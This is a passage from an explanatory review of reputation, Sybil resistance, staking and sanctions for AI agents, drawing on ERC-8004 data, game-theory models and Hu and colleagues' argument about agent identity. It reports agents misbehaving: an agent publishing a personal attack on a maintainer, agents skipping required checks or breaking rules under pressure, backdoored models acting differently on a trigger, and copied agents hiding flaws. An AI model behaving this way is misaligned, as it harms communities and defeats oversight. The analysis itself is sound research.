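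Ben doesn't always need a whole duplicate forum, because the theorem holds even if an attacker can add only one extra account, as Loiseau explains in his university lectures, *Network Economics* (2016). The theorem applies to PageRank, Google's method of ranking a web page by the links it receives and the rank of the pages they come from.

The solution is to give up symmetry and calculate trust from a known starting point, such as a member the person asking already trusts. One method, called maximum flow, treats trust as water flowing through pipes from that member, each pipe as wide as the trust that one member places in the next. Ben can make the pipes between his fake accounts as wide as he likes, but they receive no more water than real members send towards them, so he can't raise his own score. He may still overtake other members by lowering their scores. Loiseau lists another method,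 PathRank, that prevents this as well.

*Anduin* (2026) applies maximum flow to marketplaces where AI agents buy and sell services. A seller's score cannot exceed the total the buyer has settled with sellers it already knows. Fake accounts cannot change this total, because it comes from the buyer's own dealings. However, if several sellers reach this limit, the buyer cannot tell which is best.

Other defences start from several trusted members and spread trust outwards along their connections. According to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), these defences assume that honest members are well connected with each other and have few links to fake accounts. Attacks at the edge of the network can defeat these defences. Agents may also make the assumption less safe, because an agent that submits small, useful fixes to dozens of projects can collect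 many real links before it misbehaves. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) proposes stricter requirements than Cheng and Friedman's for networks whose members do work for one another.

Asymmetric methods also bring back the distrust of newcomers, because an honest beginner whom nobody knows receives no trust, just like a fake account. Until the beginner earns a link to an existing member, they are in much the same position as the newcomers who pay dues in Friedman and Resnick's game. Accounts also no longer have a single reputation that everyone can look up, since two members who start from different acquaintances may get different scores for the same account.

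### What changes when the players are agents

Friedman and Resnick already assumed that new names are free, so in their model agents cannot make names any easier to get. Agents mainly reduce the effort of using a new name. A person who returns in disguise has to write the posts, do the work and avoid giving herself away, whereas an operator can copy the old agent's configuration to a new account and let it run.

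An agent with a long record and many customers can have a lot to lose by abandoning its identity, even if a new one is free. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) distinguish the cost of a new identity from the wider losses involved in getting back to a valuable position, which include lost business partners and the time it takes to rebuild demand. MJ Rathbun, whose account mainly offered small fixes to strangers, had very little to lose.

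Probation measured in contributions is easier for agents because they can work faster. Ten accepted fixes might take a volunteer two months and an agent an afternoon. Measuring probation in months removes this advantage but rewards operators who open accounts early and let them age. Gatta and colleagues note that creating, running and coordinating many identities can be automated, so many accounts need not take an operator much more time than a few.

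Game theory assumes a player who receives the payoffs and chooses with the future in mind. An agent without memory does not fit this description well. Unless the consequences of cheating appear in its instructions or files, the next period has no influence on its choice, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. With that discount factor, even permanent distrust would not deter the agent in the invented example.

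If the operator is the player, the theory and its remedies apply much as they do to people. With identifiers issued once per person, someone who runs ten agents would have to put them all under one name or find nine people willing to lend theirs. But the operator may hardly notice the distrust. If they lose 1 each period instead of 2, they lose only 9 from permanent distrust, and no length of probation outweighs a gain of 10. MJ Rathbun's operator, who expected nothing worse than closed requests and a blocked account, may well have had this little to lose.

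The proofs also assume that mistakes are rare, with a probability below 10% in the dues-paying game. Agents may break rules far more often. One agent that Yang and colleagues tested almost always skipped the required checks unless someone corrected it. Under the dues-paying convention, such an agent would return to newcomer status after almost every contribution. It would learn nothing from this, but other members would at least know not to rely on its work.

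## Reputation and deposits in markets for AI agents

In Friedman and Resnick's model, players can look up what every name has done. Developers around Ethereum are building a similar record for AI agents that sell services to strangers. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together and no single company can edit. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a standard for this record in August 2025. According to Singh (2026), its authors came from the cryptocurrency wallet maker MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase.

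ERC-8004 defines three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token, which points to a file describing what the agent does and how to reach it. The reputation registry stores ratings from clients. The validation registry would store the results of independent checks, such as rerunning the agent's job. The identity and reputation registries went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026, and on BNB Smart Chain and Base a few days later. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no working validation registry on any of the three blockchains by 13 May.

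### A lasting token without a lasting controller

An agent registered under ERC-8004 has a persistent identity in the narrow sense that its token's number never changes. But whoever holds the token controls the identity and can transfer it. Ethereum's specification presents this as an advantage, because people can browse and transfer agents with software that already handles such tokens. The ratings stay with the token, so a buyer can acquire a good record that somebody else earned.

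A careful client can see in the ledger that a token has moved to another wallet, but not whether a different person is behind the new wallet. Another Ethereum proposal, ERC-8217, would make changes of control harder to notice. It ties an agent's identity to a second token, whose owner controls the agent. When the second token is transferred, the agent has a new controller, but the ownership record in ERC-8004 stays the same.

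Transfers were common at first. Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, counted 1,961 transfers in about two weeks, involving 1,816 of the first 10,000 agents. Many may not have been sales. Xiong and colleagues describe one account, associated with a platform called Nookplot, that received 6,975 tokens at registration and sent nearly all of them to separate addresses.

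One person can also hold as many tokens as they like. In Liu's data, 394 wallets owned the 10,000 agents, and ten wallets owned just over half of the agents. Friedman and Resnick's remedy depends on an intermediary who refuses to certify anyone twice, and ERC-8004 has no such intermediary.

### What the ratings are worth

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and every rating on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

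| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
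| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

They flagged reviewers whose wallets had received their first money from the same source, directly or through other wallets. This suggests that the same party controls the wallets but does not prove it, since unrelated people can get their first coins from the same place. Bulk rating is also not always fraud. Liu found that a single address had submitted 645 of the 980 ratings in his data, covering 576 agents. He attributes such activity to automated services that monitor whether agents are running.

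Even if some of the flagged reviewers are harmless, the registry offers little protection against the others. It stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by using a second wallet. It also puts no practical limit on the size of a rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero. If the registry capped ratings at 100, a single top rating would still lift the median agent's average to 90.

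An earlier version of Ethereum's specification limited scores to the range from 0 to 100 and accepted ratings only from clients whom the agent had authorised. That would have kept out strangers with a grudge, but it would also have let a dishonest agent choose its reviewers. According to the specification, fake ratings were still possible, and other services would work out which reviewers deserve trust. Xiong and colleagues report that no service does this yet.

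A bad rating on ERC-8004 may therefore come from a cheated client or from a competitor who spent a quarter of a cent on it, so it is a poor warning to others. Little money has depended on these scores so far. Among agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median agent had received $0.70. The researchers did not establish whether false ratings had caused anyone a loss.

### One theft and a fresh start

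Accurate ratings would not necessarily keep agents honest. In the model by Gatta and colleagues, ratings reflect the quality of an agent's work, but the agent may still choose to exploit its reputation for gain rather than protect it.

The model describes a reputation with two numbers between 0 and 1. The *reputation level*, F, is how good the ratings are. The *depth of the record*, M, is how much recent evidence supports them. Together they determine the *business volume*, v(F, M), the value that clients entrust to the agent in one period. Volume rises with both numbers and is zero if either is zero. In their numerical work, Gatta and colleagues use v = √(F × M). An agent with excellent ratings (F = 0.81) but a thin record (M = 0.04) gets 18% of the maximum volume. With the same ratings and a record of M = 0.64, it gets 72%.

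In every period the agent chooses whether to work honestly or steal. If it works honestly, it earns a fee on the volume and decides how much to spend on quality, which brings better ratings and more business later. If it steals, for example by taking payment for twenty jobs and delivering none, it keeps a fixed share of the volume, pays the cost of restarting and carries on with a worse reputation.

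A better reputation makes honest work more valuable because it brings in more fees, but it also makes theft more valuable because clients entrust more to the agent. Suppose the fee is 5% of volume, a thief can take 50%, and reputations change very slowly. An extra 100 of volume is then worth 50 to a thief, once, and 5 per period to an honest agent. The total value of those fees depends on the discount factor, which is the weight the agent gives to a gain or loss one period away. With a factor of 0.95, the fees add up to 100, so a better reputation makes the agent more reluctant to steal. With a factor of 0.8, they add up to only 25, so each good rating makes theft more tempting.

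An impatient agent might work honestly while it has little business and steal once it has enough. Clients who rely on ratings would trust it most just before the theft. An operator who expects to shut the agent down in a month has the same incentive, even if the agent itself plans carefully.

### Keeping a damaged name or taking a new one

After a theft, the agent in the model either keeps its old identity with a worse rating or starts again with a new one. Keeping the old identity can reduce its volume only slightly. For example, an agent with F = 0.9 and M = 0.8 gets 85% of the maximum volume. If it steals, it receives the worst possible rating, but the rating system gives the latest period a weight of only 10%, so F falls to 0.81. If M stays the same, the agent still gets about 80% of the maximum volume. With a new identity, it would start at F = 0.01 and M = 0.01, the values that Gatta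 and colleagues use, and get 1%.

They prove that, if the value of future business is held fixed, letting an established agent keep more of its reputation after a theft never makes theft less attractive. In Friedman and Resnick's game, cheats want new names because the community welcomes newcomers, so a new name lets them escape punishment. Here, by contrast, newcomers get little business, so being forced to start over is the punishment. A marketplace that only averages a theft into a long record is too lenient, because much of the agent's reputation survives.

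Under ERC-8004, a thief can keep its old token instead of starting over, and each marketplace has to decide for itself whether to keep dealing with it. Because tokens are transferable, a banned thief may also be able to skip most of the work of rebuilding a reputation by buying a token with a good record, in which case starting over would cost only the price of that token.

### How large a deposit has to be

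A deposit, or stake, is a way to punish an operator whom nobody can identify. The operator locks up money before the agent starts work and forfeits it if the agent misbehaves. Nobody has to find the operator afterwards, and the agent does not need to remember anything. Returning under a new account also becomes expensive, because every new account needs its own deposit.

Gatta and colleagues first compare theft with honest work in a single period. The stake is a share of the volume, and locking it up has a cost, since the money could earn a return elsewhere. Theft stops paying more than honest work, even at the maximum volume, when the stake reaches

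(theft share − fee − restart cost / maximum volume) / (1 − cost of capital).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thief can take 0.5 of the volume, the fee is 0.05, a restart costs 20, the maximum volume is 100 and the cost of capital is 0.02 per period. The threshold stake is (0.5 − 0.05 − 0.2) / 0.98, or about 25.5% of volume. At the maximum volume, a thief takes 50, loses the stake of 25.5 and pays 20 to restart, leaving 4.5. An honest agent earns 5 in fees and pays about 0.5 for the locked money, also leaving about 4.5. Without a stake, the thief would make 30.

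The threshold depends heavily on how much an agent loses by restarting under a new identity. It rises to 45.9% if the new identity is free and immediately as good as the old one.

The formula leaves out the cost of doing the work. If honest work at full volume cost the agent 3, the stake would have to be about 28.6%. The formula also leaves out future income, which usually matters more. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no stake, an honest agent at full volume earns fees with a present value of 50. If a thief's new identity attracts hardly any business, the theft is worth little more than 30, so the agent does better by staying honest even without a stake. But if the thief is back at full volume in the next period, it can make 30 every period, which has a present value of 300.

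If thieves recover their reputations immediately, a theft does not reduce their future income, so the one-period comparison is correct. The slower the recovery, the more the formula overstates the necessary stake. On ERC-8004, where a rating costs a few cents at most, a thief may recover quickly unless clients ignore unverified reviews.

### What the full model adds

Gatta and colleagues also solve the model numerically with all future income included, comparing the value of theft and honest work for each combination of F and M. They assume that a thief takes 70% of the volume, the fee is 6%, and a restart costs 5% of the maximum volume. None of these figures was measured in a real market. Theft generally pays in fewer cases when the stake is higher, when the agent gives more weight to future income, and when a thief has to start again under a new identity.

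One set of calculations shows how much future income can lower the stake needed to keep agents honest. It assumes that reputations hardly change from one period to the next, that the discount factor is 0.9 and that the cost of capital is 3%. The one-period formula would require a stake of about 61% of volume. In the full solution, a stake of 30%, the highest tested, is enough to make honesty pay at every level of reputation. If reputations never changed, the equations give a necessary stake of only about 8%.

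That limiting case favours reputation as much as possible, because a thief who restarts never recovers. The 61% applies if reputation deters nobody. A real market would fall between these two cases, so anyone setting a stake needs to know how long a new agent takes to win business. The simple pattern also no longer holds when reputations change faster, and a better rating can then make theft more tempting for some agents and less tempting for others.

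### The price that honest agents pay

Stakes cost even honest agents money. In the invented example, an honest agent at full volume spends a tenth of its fee income on keeping the stake locked. If the fee were 0.5% instead of 5%, the formula would require a stake of 30.1%, and locking it would cost 0.6% of volume, more than the agent earns. Gatta and colleagues rule out such cases by assumption, but warn that excessive stakes could defeat their purpose by making honest work unprofitable.

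A higher stake can also make theft more tempting for an agent with a lot of business, because an honest agent pays for the locked money in every period, whereas a thief loses the stake once. Under the paper's assumptions about costs, and with reputations that never change, the added temptation is never enough to turn an honest agent into a thief.

The stake may also lower the quality of honest work. It grows with the volume of business, so extra business is worth less and the agent has less reason to spend money on earning better ratings. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents theft.

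Honest agents can also lose their deposits by mistake. If an agent wrongly lost its stake of 25.5 in one period out of a hundred, this would add an average loss of 0.26 per period, half as much as it pays for the locked money. How often this happens depends on who decides when a deposit is forfeited. ERC-8004 leaves that decision to the services that check agents' work.

In the forum discussion of *ERC-8004*, a developer describes one such service, AgentChain, for computing jobs. A worker locks up collateral and delivers a result, which anyone watching can challenge within a set period. If someone does, the two sides narrow their disagreement to a single step of the computation, which takes 11 rounds for a job of four billion steps. A proof settles that step, and the loser forfeits the collateral. This is the developer's own account, but the method makes sense for work that a computer can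 check. Xiong and colleagues suggest that reviewers also put up stakes and lose them after a successful dispute, though proving that a rating was unfair is much harder.

### Could volunteer projects use deposits?

A volunteer project such as matplotlib pays no fees and holds no deposits. Its closest equivalent to business volume is the trust maintainers place in an account, for example when they merge its code without checking every line. The warning about valuable reputations applies here too, because someone could submit useful fixes for a year in order to slip in malicious code once. The better their record, the more damage they could do. Maintainers can reduce the temptation by continuing to review trusted contributors' code.

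The rest of the model fits less well. Gatta and colleagues assume a positive fee. Without one, an agent's only reason to build a reputation is to abuse it later. Human volunteers have other reasons to contribute, such as enjoying the work, learning from it and making a name that employers recognise. MJ Rathbun's operator ran the agent as an experiment, which they could have continued under any account name.

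MJ Rathbun also did its damage without earning anyone's trust. In the model, an agent without a reputation has nothing to steal and so no reason to misbehave. But any new account can publish a personal attack or flood a project with poor code, and treating established members well does not prevent this.

A deposit could deter some of this, but the formula cannot be used to set the amount, because it gives a percentage of a volume that volunteers do not have. A project would have to choose a flat sum. Even a small deposit might have persuaded MJ Rathbun's operator to read the agent's messages more carefully. But like Friedman and Resnick's entry fee, it could keep out people with little money. If only agents had to pay, operators would have a reason to pass their agents off as people.

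Maintainers would also have to decide when a contributor forfeits the money. AgentChain's method would not help them, because computation cannot settle whether a blog post is fair criticism or a personal attack. If matplotlib had also kept a deposit when Shambaugh closed the pull request, more people might have believed MJ Rathbun's accusation of prejudice.

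## The argument that language-model agents cannot carry a reputation

A rating helps the next client only if the agent behind the name will behave much as it did before. In *Dissociative Identity*, presented at a June 2026 conference on fairness and accountability, Hu and colleagues argue that language-model agents cannot meet this requirement, however well a community designs its ratings.

The title of Hu and colleagues' paper refers to dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has several personality states with gaps in memory between them. They compare rating an agent to giving such a person a credit score, since one personality may have run up debts and another may apply for the loan. Legal scholars have proposed holding each personality responsible separately, treating the personalities as symptoms, or holding the body responsible whichever personality acted. Courts have never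 settled the question, and Hu and colleagues think agents are a harder case because they lack even a shared body. But an operator could be held responsible instead, since the same person may run every version of an agent.

### What a reputation needs

Hu and colleagues describe reputation as a feedback loop. When an Uber driver treats his passengers badly, they give him low ratings, which the platform combines into a score. A low score deters other customers, and if it falls below a threshold, the platform removes him. The score therefore informs customers and punishes the driver, which gives him a reason to behave better on his next trip, when he will be rated again.

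The paper lists eight conditions for this loop and four features that keep agents from meeting them: an agent's parts can be swapped, its persona (the character it presents) can be changed, its memory can be detached, and copying it takes almost no effort.

| Condition | What it requires | Features said to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | The rated party lasts, so old ratings still apply to it | Swappable parts, free copying |
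| Behavioural continuity | Past behaviour predicts future behaviour | Changeable persona, swappable parts |
| Iteration | The same parties deal with each other repeatedly | Changeable persona, swappable parts |
| Memory | Both the rated party and the community keep records | Detachable memory, free copying |
| Observability | Others see the behaviour or get reliable reports of it | Changeable persona, swappable parts |
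| Sanction sensitivity | A bad reputation hurts the rated party | Detachable memory, free copying |
| Costly identity | A new name is expensive | Swappable parts, free copying |
| Social learning | Others see what happens to offenders and learn from it | Detachable memory, free copying |

The argument about observability uses a formula by Nowak and Sigmund. In their model, people help strangers because others notice and will help them later. This cooperation can last only if q > c/b, where q is the probability of knowing the other person's reputation, c is the cost of helping and b is the benefit to the person helped. If a code review takes the reviewer one hour and saves the contributor four, q has to exceed 0.25. Suppose reviewers know the records of 40% of contributors, but half of these records are useless because an operator has since replaced the agent's model. Reviewers then have a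 usable record in only 20% of cases, which is below the 25% threshold for cooperation to last.

Hu and colleagues trace all eight conditions to the human body, which lasts, suffers and cannot be easily duplicated. This explanation fits some conditions better than others. For example, buyers can see an eBay seller's ratings because eBay publishes them, and the community remembers them because eBay keeps a database.

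Their definition of sanction sensitivity also shifts. At first they require only that a bad reputation have negative consequences that change later behaviour or restrict participation. In the list of conditions, they require the rated party to experience the damage as harmful, and they support this with brain research in which social exclusion activated a region involved in physical pain. Blocking an account restricts participation, so it meets the first definition even if the rated party feels nothing.

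In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) answer a similar objection, that penalties cannot influence something without fear or pain. They reply that an agent only has to behave in a goal-oriented way for penalties to influence it. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) is more doubtful, because the motivations of AI agents may differ greatly from those of people and companies. Only experiments can show how much a given agent responds to the threat of a penalty.

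### When the record and the behaviour come apart

Hu and colleagues' most convincing point is that ratings attach to an agent's name, account or wallet address, while its behaviour comes from its configuration. Other researchers have proposed giving agents identifiers like aircraft tail numbers. Hu and colleagues object that modifying an aircraft leaves physical traces and requires a new certificate, whereas an operator can alter an agent without anyone noticing.

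Sometimes even the operator does not notice that an agent has changed. In February 2026, Paul, a personal agent running Claude Opus 4.5 on a customised version of OpenClaw, started to refer to Paul as somebody else and claimed that it could not message its user on the chat service Discord. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, traced the problem to the software, which supplied Paul's persona instructions when a session began but left them out when it resumed, while the name and conversation history stayed the same.

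He recreated the fault in 40 sessions, each with one or more automated status checks followed by a message from the user. In 37 of them the agent failed in at least one way, for example by treating Paul as a third party. When the software supplied the instructions every time, none of 20 sessions failed. The change was also easy to miss. Eighteen agents had gone back to chatting normally, but when he asked who was speaking, 17 of them said they were Claude rather than Paul. These failures show that a name and a full history are not enough to keep an agent the same, but they concern the agent's identity and its contact with the user, so they do not show that Paul would have done other work badly.

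Replacing the model can also change behaviour. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with the same persona and the same notes about past decisions. It put the agents under pressure to break rules in 12 regulated fields, for instance through urgency or a demanding manager. Across 5,760 runs, some changes of model significantly affected how well the agent followed the rules and others did not. Every model had promised full compliance beforehand, so asking the agent would not have revealed the difference. Hu and colleagues go too far in claiming that replacing the model always produces a behaviourally distinct agent. An agent's record can still be a good guide to its behaviour after the change, but someone has to test the new model with the old persona and notes to find out whether it is.

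Starting again under a new name is simpler. If maintainers have closed a coding agent's last thirty pull requests, its operator can open a new account with the same configuration, and the next project's maintainers will take it for a beginner. Communities can respond to such whitewashing by distrusting newcomers, but this causes the loss that Friedman and Resnick calculated. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) discusses having new agents inherit their creators' reputation, which would help wherever the community knows who the creator is.

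Someone can also copy a trusted agent. Hu and colleagues describe an attacker who sends a model many queries, builds an imitation from its answers, modifies it and offers it under another name. An imitation of a well-rated contract-checking agent, for example, might give the same answers on ordinary contracts but overlook one unfair clause that the attacker likes to use. Clients who judge it by a few samples may trust it as much as the original. But the imitation has no ratings of its own, so clients who rely on ratings would treat it as a newcomer.

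Copying can even make a record more informative. If an operator runs a thousand copies of one configuration under one name, every rating describes that configuration, and clients may learn more about it in a day than they would about a human seller in a year. This works only as long as the operator does not change the configuration.

Hu and colleagues add that an unchanged agent can also mislead people. They cite models that researchers trained to behave well in evaluations but differently when a trigger appeared, and later safety training did not remove this behavior. From this and similar findings they conclude that an agent's score is systematically misleading, whereas a human's is only imprecise. The examples show that such switching is possible, but it would have to be common to support the conclusion.

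### Hart's four reasons to punish

Hu and colleagues argue that punishing agents is also pointless. They consider four justifications of punishment from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart: deterrence, retribution, incapacitation and rehabilitation.

Proponents of this argument say deterrence fails because an agent carries no expectation of punishment from one session to the next. They imagine a "virtual jail", in which someone writes into an agent's context that it has been punished. The agent may produce remorseful sentences, but the lesson disappears when the context is cleared. This is true of an agent that saves nothing, but if the penalty were recorded in a file that loads in every session, the agent would not need to remember it. It is uncertain whether the agent would care. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that models trained on human text may respond to disapproval from other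 agents, but that nobody knows whether this changes their later conduct.

Retribution requires an offender who can suffer, and Hu and colleagues argue that an agent that cannot suffer cannot deserve punishment. They cite a survey of 3,559 people who wanted to punish AI even though they recognised that this would achieve neither deterrence nor retribution. *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2021) found this conflict in a main study of 3,315 participants from the United States, which was repeated with a representative sample of 244. Participants read about harm caused by an AI program, a robot or a human in medicine or war. On a four-point scale, their wish to punish averaged 1.42 for AI programs and robots, compared with 2.41 for humans.

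Before reading about the harm, the participants assigned to an AI program or a robot rated what punishing it would achieve, on a five-point scale centred on zero. They doubted that punishment would deter it (−0.75) or serve as retribution (−0.89). But they tended to think that AI and robots could learn from their wrongful actions (0.55), a finding Hu and colleagues leave out. The survey measures public opinion in 2021, so it cannot show whether today's agents learn. But it suggests that communities will face demands to punish agents even from people who expect punishment to achieve little. Lima and colleagues also suggest that punishing an AI may teach humans that an action is wrong.

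Incapacitation means removing the offender from the community. Hu and colleagues consider this futile because the same configuration can be relaunched in seconds. In most cases, though, an agent returns only if somebody wants it back, pays for it and finds a community that will admit it. A community could ban the underlying model to stop every copy, but *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that this would also punish "innocent" instances. An effective ban would therefore have to apply to the operator, which is broader than banning one account but narrower than banning the model.

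Hu and colleagues take rehabilitation to require moral growth. They do not count retraining, because it is a technical process that operators carry out without the agent coming to see that it did wrong. This distinction may matter to a philosopher of punishment, but a maintainer who only wants contributors to run the tests can ignore it.

### Sanctions that work through the operator

A ban can also prompt the operator to edit the agent's instructions. Yang and colleagues' experiment showed that such edits work for some rules. For the sanction to work this way, the operator must read the complaint and mind losing access, but the agent need not fear anything.

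Hu and colleagues expect this route to close gradually. They say that today's commercial model services still have identifiable operators who can bear the consequences. But as agents delegate to other agents, a person may take the blame for actions they barely understood or controlled, and eventually some agents have no responsible person at all. Hu and colleagues give examples of such agents but no figures on how common they are.

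MJ Rathbun does not fit this progression. Its operator had full control but stayed anonymous. A project can address this by asking who runs an agent before admitting it, without first deciding what an agent is.

Companies are an obvious counterexample to the claim that reputation depends on a body. Hu and colleagues reply that people with bodies stand behind them: shareholders lose money, executives face prosecution and employees lose their jobs. This is a fair description of companies, but it weakens their case against agents, because an operator who loses customers or access can stand behind an agent in the same way. Companies also change their staff, suppliers and products, yet customers can still rely on the company's name because the owners would lose money if they let quality fall. Something with swappable parts can therefore have a reputation if whoever swaps the parts has something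 to lose.

### Warning others about an agent that never learns

According to Hu and colleagues, agents cannot learn from each other's punishments because each works in its own context window, without a shared social world. But software can load a public record into any number of context windows. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests having agents read about the punishments that earlier offenders on a platform received. A warning can also protect the community without improving other members' behaviour, as long as they avoid the offender.

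Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, tested this with simulated agents that follow fixed rules and cannot learn from a bad rating. The agents consult a rating service called Cairn before dealing with another agent and report to it afterwards. Some offenders answer correctly at first and then always wrongly. Cairn detected 95% of them within the simulated period and the rest when the simulation ran longer.

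Cairn halves the weight of old ratings every three days, so a good history soon stops protecting an agent that has changed. It also limits the influence of any single rating. An unrated agent starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the worst possible rating lowers its score only to 0.458. On ERC-8004, by contrast, one extreme rating could ruin the average of the most-rated agent.

In the simulation, offenders that never learn keep failing their partners even after Cairn detects them. A detected agent gets little work and its bad ratings fade. Others then try it again, it fails them again, and Cairn flags it again. Detection gets worse if agents avoid low-rated partners altogether, because nobody collects new evidence about them. Chard and colleagues measured how well the system identified agents that always gave wrong answers, using a score where 1 means that it found all of them and flagged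 no others. It scored 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.07 when they dealt only with partners whose ratings passed a fixed threshold.

Cairn also fails suddenly once honest raters lose their majority. If one operator can run hundreds of raters, a dishonest majority may be easy to create. Hu and colleagues are right to worry about free copying here, although the danger comes from the people writing the warnings rather than the offender's inability to learn.

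### Better models and coherent identities

Hu and colleagues argue that better models would not make reputation work for agents. Training may make the persona steadier, but the operator can still replace the model, wipe the memory or start a copy. That is correct, but communities would have less need for reputations if the few model families behind most agents all became reliable at following community rules, because it would matter less which one an operator used.

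Continual learning, in which a model's weights keep changing while it is in use, might allow an agent to learn from sanctions. Hu and colleagues reply that constant change would make the agent's past behaviour a worse guide to its future behaviour. The same is true of a person who learns from a rebuke, and communities rebuke newcomers to bring about that kind of change. The conditions Hu and colleagues set require behaviour that is steady but also changes after punishment, and people have reputations despite this tension. Hu and colleagues have a stronger reply to the objection that human identity is also fluid, since nobody can copy a person, run the copies side by side or reset them to last week's state.

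They also report, critically, the more hopeful view in *The Artificial Self* (2026) by Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues. They say Douglas and colleagues treat an AI system's identity as a design choice. The system could identify with a single running instance, the weights, the persona, or the whole arrangement of model, instructions and tools. In experiments, changing this boundary altered behaviour as much as changing the system's goals did, and interviewers' expectations influenced how models described themselves. Douglas and colleagues want to help AI systems develop coherent and cooperative models of themselves.

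Hu and colleagues accept the experimental results but reject this remedy, because "a coherent persona is still a persona, not a self". But a community does not need the agent to have a self. An agent that consistently treated its account's record as its own and acted to protect it would meet several of the eight conditions, whether or not it had a self. This coherence would last only as long as the operator maintained it, though, and Paul lost its persona through a software fault.

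Designers also cannot count on models to prefer coherent identities. In *incoherent ai identities can also be stable*, a follow-up experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, models rated different descriptions of what they are. They mostly preferred the coherent ones, but an incoherent version of the "Character" identity scored higher than the coherent "Collective" identity.

### Constraints set in advance

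Hu and colleagues would rather restrict agents beforehand than rate them afterwards. They propose tying an agent's identity cryptographically to its configuration, so that any change to the model, instructions, tools or memory triggers a new evaluation. Software would also check the agent's actions against what the agent is supposed to do, and the platform would automatically restrict, quarantine or stop an agent that deviated.

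On a code-hosting site, such a system might refuse any pull request that has not passed the tests and suspend an agent that opens fifty in an hour. It would work on an agent with no memory and no fear of punishment, and it resembles the external enforcement that Yang and colleagues recommend. But it works best on misconduct that software can recognise. MJ Rathbun's operator had told it to write blog posts, so a monitor would have had to distinguish a personal attack from legitimate criticism. Matplotlib also had no control over the blog.

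Under the proposal, a change of configuration also resets the agent's reputation, which implies that an unchanged configuration can have one. Hu and colleagues acknowledge but do not resolve a "granularity problem" about which changes should count. If every saved note counts, an agent that keeps daily notes never builds up a record, and an operator who corrects its instructions after a rebuke also erases its good ratings. If only a new model counts, an operator can make a helpful agent malicious by rewriting its instructions while keeping its reputation.

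*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes fingerprinting both an agent's behaviour and its underlying algorithm, which might show whether a change to the agent matters. Kang and colleagues found that some changes of model made no significant difference, which supports checking behaviour. But Hu and colleagues expect an arms race over these fingerprints, presumably because operators would learn to imitate them. They also note that insurers lack the actuarial basis to cover agents, and that nobody has explored how these mechanisms would work together.

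Hu and colleagues admit that constant monitoring is surveillance. They defend it by arguing that agents have no relevant privacy interests and that monitors would check compliance, not the content of people's conversations. In practice, it is hard to check compliance without reading private content. For example, a monitor has to read a user's email to find out whether an agent has leaked a secret from it.

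## Experiments that rebuked, fined or rated language-model agents

Experiments can test Hu and colleagues' claim that agents cannot learn from penalties, but the outcome depends heavily on whether the researchers give each agent a lasting name, a memory of its own, or a record that others keep about it. No one retrained a model after a penalty in any of these experiments, so an agent could learn from a penalty only through text.

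### Ratings among agents with lasting names

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems), Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave twenty agents almost everything a reputation requires. The agents kept their names throughout, had a memory of earlier events, and stored their opinions of each other in a database called RepuNet. In the main experiments, they all ran on GPT-4o mini.

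The researchers told some agents to care about the group and others to look after themselves. After each meeting, both agents wrote a short judgement of the other and of their own standing, with a score from −1 to 1. They then decided whether to stay in contact, and could gossip about the meeting to a third agent. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma, chose whether to join an energy-saving programme, and invested money with partners who could break a promise about sharing the proceeds. The table gives the cooperation rate at the end of the runs.

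| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Agents without RepuNet also had a memory, so memory alone did not keep them cooperating. Gossip added little to stored reputations. It would also have made a poor warning system, since about 90% of it in the energy-saving scenario was praise.

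It is less clear why reputation worked so well. Agents could exclude partners who had exploited them, but they also had to write down after every meeting how others probably saw them, which may have reminded them to behave. Ren and colleagues found that agents who cooperated more had better reputations, which fits both explanations. If the reminder caused most of the effect, an operator could give an agent without memory much the same benefit by adding a line to its instructions.

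If RepuNet worked mainly through exclusion, it depends on agents keeping the same names, because it records every judgement under a name. Ren and colleagues did not test what happens when distrusted agents take new names.

### Agents that report their competitors

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) studied agents that remember less and behave worse. Each agent kept the same number as its name for all 15 rounds of a run. It always saw the rules and its goal, but its history of what it had seen and done covered only the last five rounds. The platform kept its own records for the whole run.

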